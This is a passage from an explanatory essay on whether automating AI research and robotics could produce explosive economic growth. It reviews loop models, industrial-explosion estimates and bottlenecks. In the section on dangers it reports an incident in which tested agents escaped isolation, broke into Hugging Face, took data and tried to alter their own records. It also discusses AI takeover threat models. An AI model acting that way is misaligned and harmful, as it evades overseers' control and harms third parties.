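| Software | Algorithms, data and code | Short, because a company can use many improvements almost at once |
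| Software and chip technology | Also the design of chips | Factories have to make the new chips and companies have to install them |
| The whole stack | Also the number of chips, through more factories, mines, power plants and robots | Construction, which often takes years |

The loops can reinforce one another. Let *R* again be all the research effort so far, and suppose it improves both software and chips. If software efficiency grows as *R*^0.8 and the computing power of each chip grows as *R*^0.5, then the number of AI researchers that a fixed number of chips can run grows as *R*^0.8 × *R*^0.5, or *R*^1.3. With software improvements alone, each doubling of total effort would take about 15% longer than the last, and the loop would fade. With both, each doubling would take about 19% less time than the last. The example assumes that companies replace all their chips immediately, so a real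 loop would respond much more slowly.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to the whole economy. In their model, research in one field raises productivity in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

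*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, estimates that AI would need to take over only 8% of the tasks in each sector to double the economy's long-run growth rate, and only 13% to make growth explosive. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods, because returns to research have diminished much more slowly for chips than in other sectors. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere, and output becomes infinite within six years.

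These figures assume that plentiful work on some tasks can make up for scarce work on others, an assumption Jones and Tonetti reject in their account of weak links. Davidson and colleagues find that fast enough automation can overcome such bottlenecks, but many of the remaining tasks are physical, so the result depends on what Cotra and Lee disagree about. Growth just above the threshold could also take many decades to become extreme, and the column calls its conclusion "a statement about possibility".

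The economists Trammell and Korinek reviewed models of an economy in which AI can do essentially all work, and their findings give more support to the physical objection. Automating production alone, so that machines can make more machines, would raise growth dramatically. Automating research and development would speed up this change but might not be enough to cause it. Korinek also co-wrote the paper with Davidson. The two results are compatible, since even the six-year simulation includes some automation outside software.

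### The industrial explosion

An "industrial explosion" would begin once robots could build more robots, factories and power plants without human workers. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill describe three phases: AI first directs human workers, then machines reproduce themselves, and eventually they build things atom by atom. They think the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. One reason to agree is that a factory can make the parts for another factory by known methods, while software progress requires new discoveries.

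Binder used official American tables for 2017, which show what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to calculate how fast such an economy could grow. He assumed that machines do all the work and that production methods stay the same. The economy doubles when its robots and factories have replaced whatever has worn out and added as much new equipment as they started with. Americans now consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most investment only replaces old equipment, since extra factories would have nobody to staff them. With robot workers, nearly all output could go into expansion.

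| Assumption | Time for output to double |
| --- | --- |
| 2017 methods, with output reinvested | About 1 year |
| The same, allowing for construction delays | Well under 2 years |
| 2017 methods, with half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| Methods adapted to robots | 4 to 8 months |

The last row is Binder's central estimate in *The AI industrial explosion part 3*. Forethought's researchers go further and discuss the case for output doubling every week. At that rate it would double 52 times in a year, so limits on natural resources would stop the growth very soon.

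These speeds apply to an economy that has already switched to making mostly robots, machinery and energy. Starting from today's economy takes longer. In *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, Binder finds that energy production would need about four years to double and about two more to double again. Robot production could rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, much faster than in the yearly-doubling example, because investors would invest heavily in it.

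Binder's results show what would happen if AI could control robots well enough to replace people, but not when it will be able to. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, similarly objected that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is.

### What would still take time

A superhuman AI might change little outside computers at first, because it would start with the factories, laboratories and power plants people had already built. Chan and colleagues accept that it might not speed up technological progress much, since scientists would still need time to run experiments, suppliers would have to learn to produce specialised materials, and new products might have to pass regulatory checks.

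Binder's account of the transition supports part of this, although he expects an explosion in the end. Investors would bid for the same machinery and construction workers as everyone else, so physical goods would become more expensive at first. More people might take factory jobs during the boom. Total production would take several years to double, which is very fast by historical standards but slow compared with what some forecasters expect from software.

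Chips and power are likely to be scarce early on. Cotra says AI companies are already straining the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of their chips, and that TSMC is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects in a year or two. Davidson and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. Four more years at that pace would multiply it more than a hundredfold, while the economy Binder describes would only double its electricity supply. More efficient chips could make up part of the difference, and AI could take a larger share of the electricity, but AI computing power cannot grow faster than the electricity supply for long.

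Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay widespread adoption within the AI industry for more than a couple of years once AI was capable enough. The industry has few consumer regulations to satisfy and is keen to automate, and AI companies could take over suppliers that moved too slowly. However, Collier pointed out that AI production depends on mines, transport and thousands of other suppliers, many of which have less reason to automate.

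Binder argues that even if people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. Lee's examples show why moving them could be difficult. A mine in Chile needs someone on site, and people who repair fibre-optic cables have to go where the cables are. Such tasks would slow the expansion, but it could still be very large.

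An earlier review, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), judged explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but thought high confidence unwarranted. It did not settle how strictly governments would regulate AI or how much physical bottlenecks would matter. Three years later, calculations of how fast machines could multiply have improved, but both questions remain open.

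### Dangers that need no robots

Some of the worst outcomes could happen before AI can automate AI research or control the physical world. A cyberattack needs only access to a network. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 of its agents, each supposedly isolated from the others, when some of them coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They took private information and tried to alter the records of what they had done. These agents had no robots and fell far short of automating AI research.

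AI could also gain physical power through people. Chan and colleagues warn that someone with secret access to a leading system might use it to win over key decision-makers, and that a state might turn a small lead in cyber operations into a decisive one. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a society by giving instructions to people wearing cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them cheaply. He doubts people would accept this.

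In biology, harmful uses of AI may arrive before protection against them. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to patients one at a time.

| Outcome | What it needs besides better AI |
| --- | --- |
| Cyberattacks | Access to networks |
| Seizure of power through people | People who cooperate, willingly or not |
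| An engineered virus | Some laboratory work, after which it spreads by itself |
| Vaccines and cures | Trials, factories and distribution |
| A military lead based on weapons production | Robots, factories, energy and raw materials |
| AI that could outlive humanity | The whole of AI production, without people |

Automating AI research could bring the first two very close, and perhaps the third. Anyone concerned mainly with those has good reason to watch research automation first. The last three depend much more on how fast industry can grow, so a forecaster interested in them should also follow robots, chip factories and electricity.

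Cotra suggests counting how many people AI still needs to sustain it. She guesses that the number today is in the tens of millions. She would want to know when it fell to thousands or hundreds, because an AI trying to take over could then manage with a small group of willing or coerced people.
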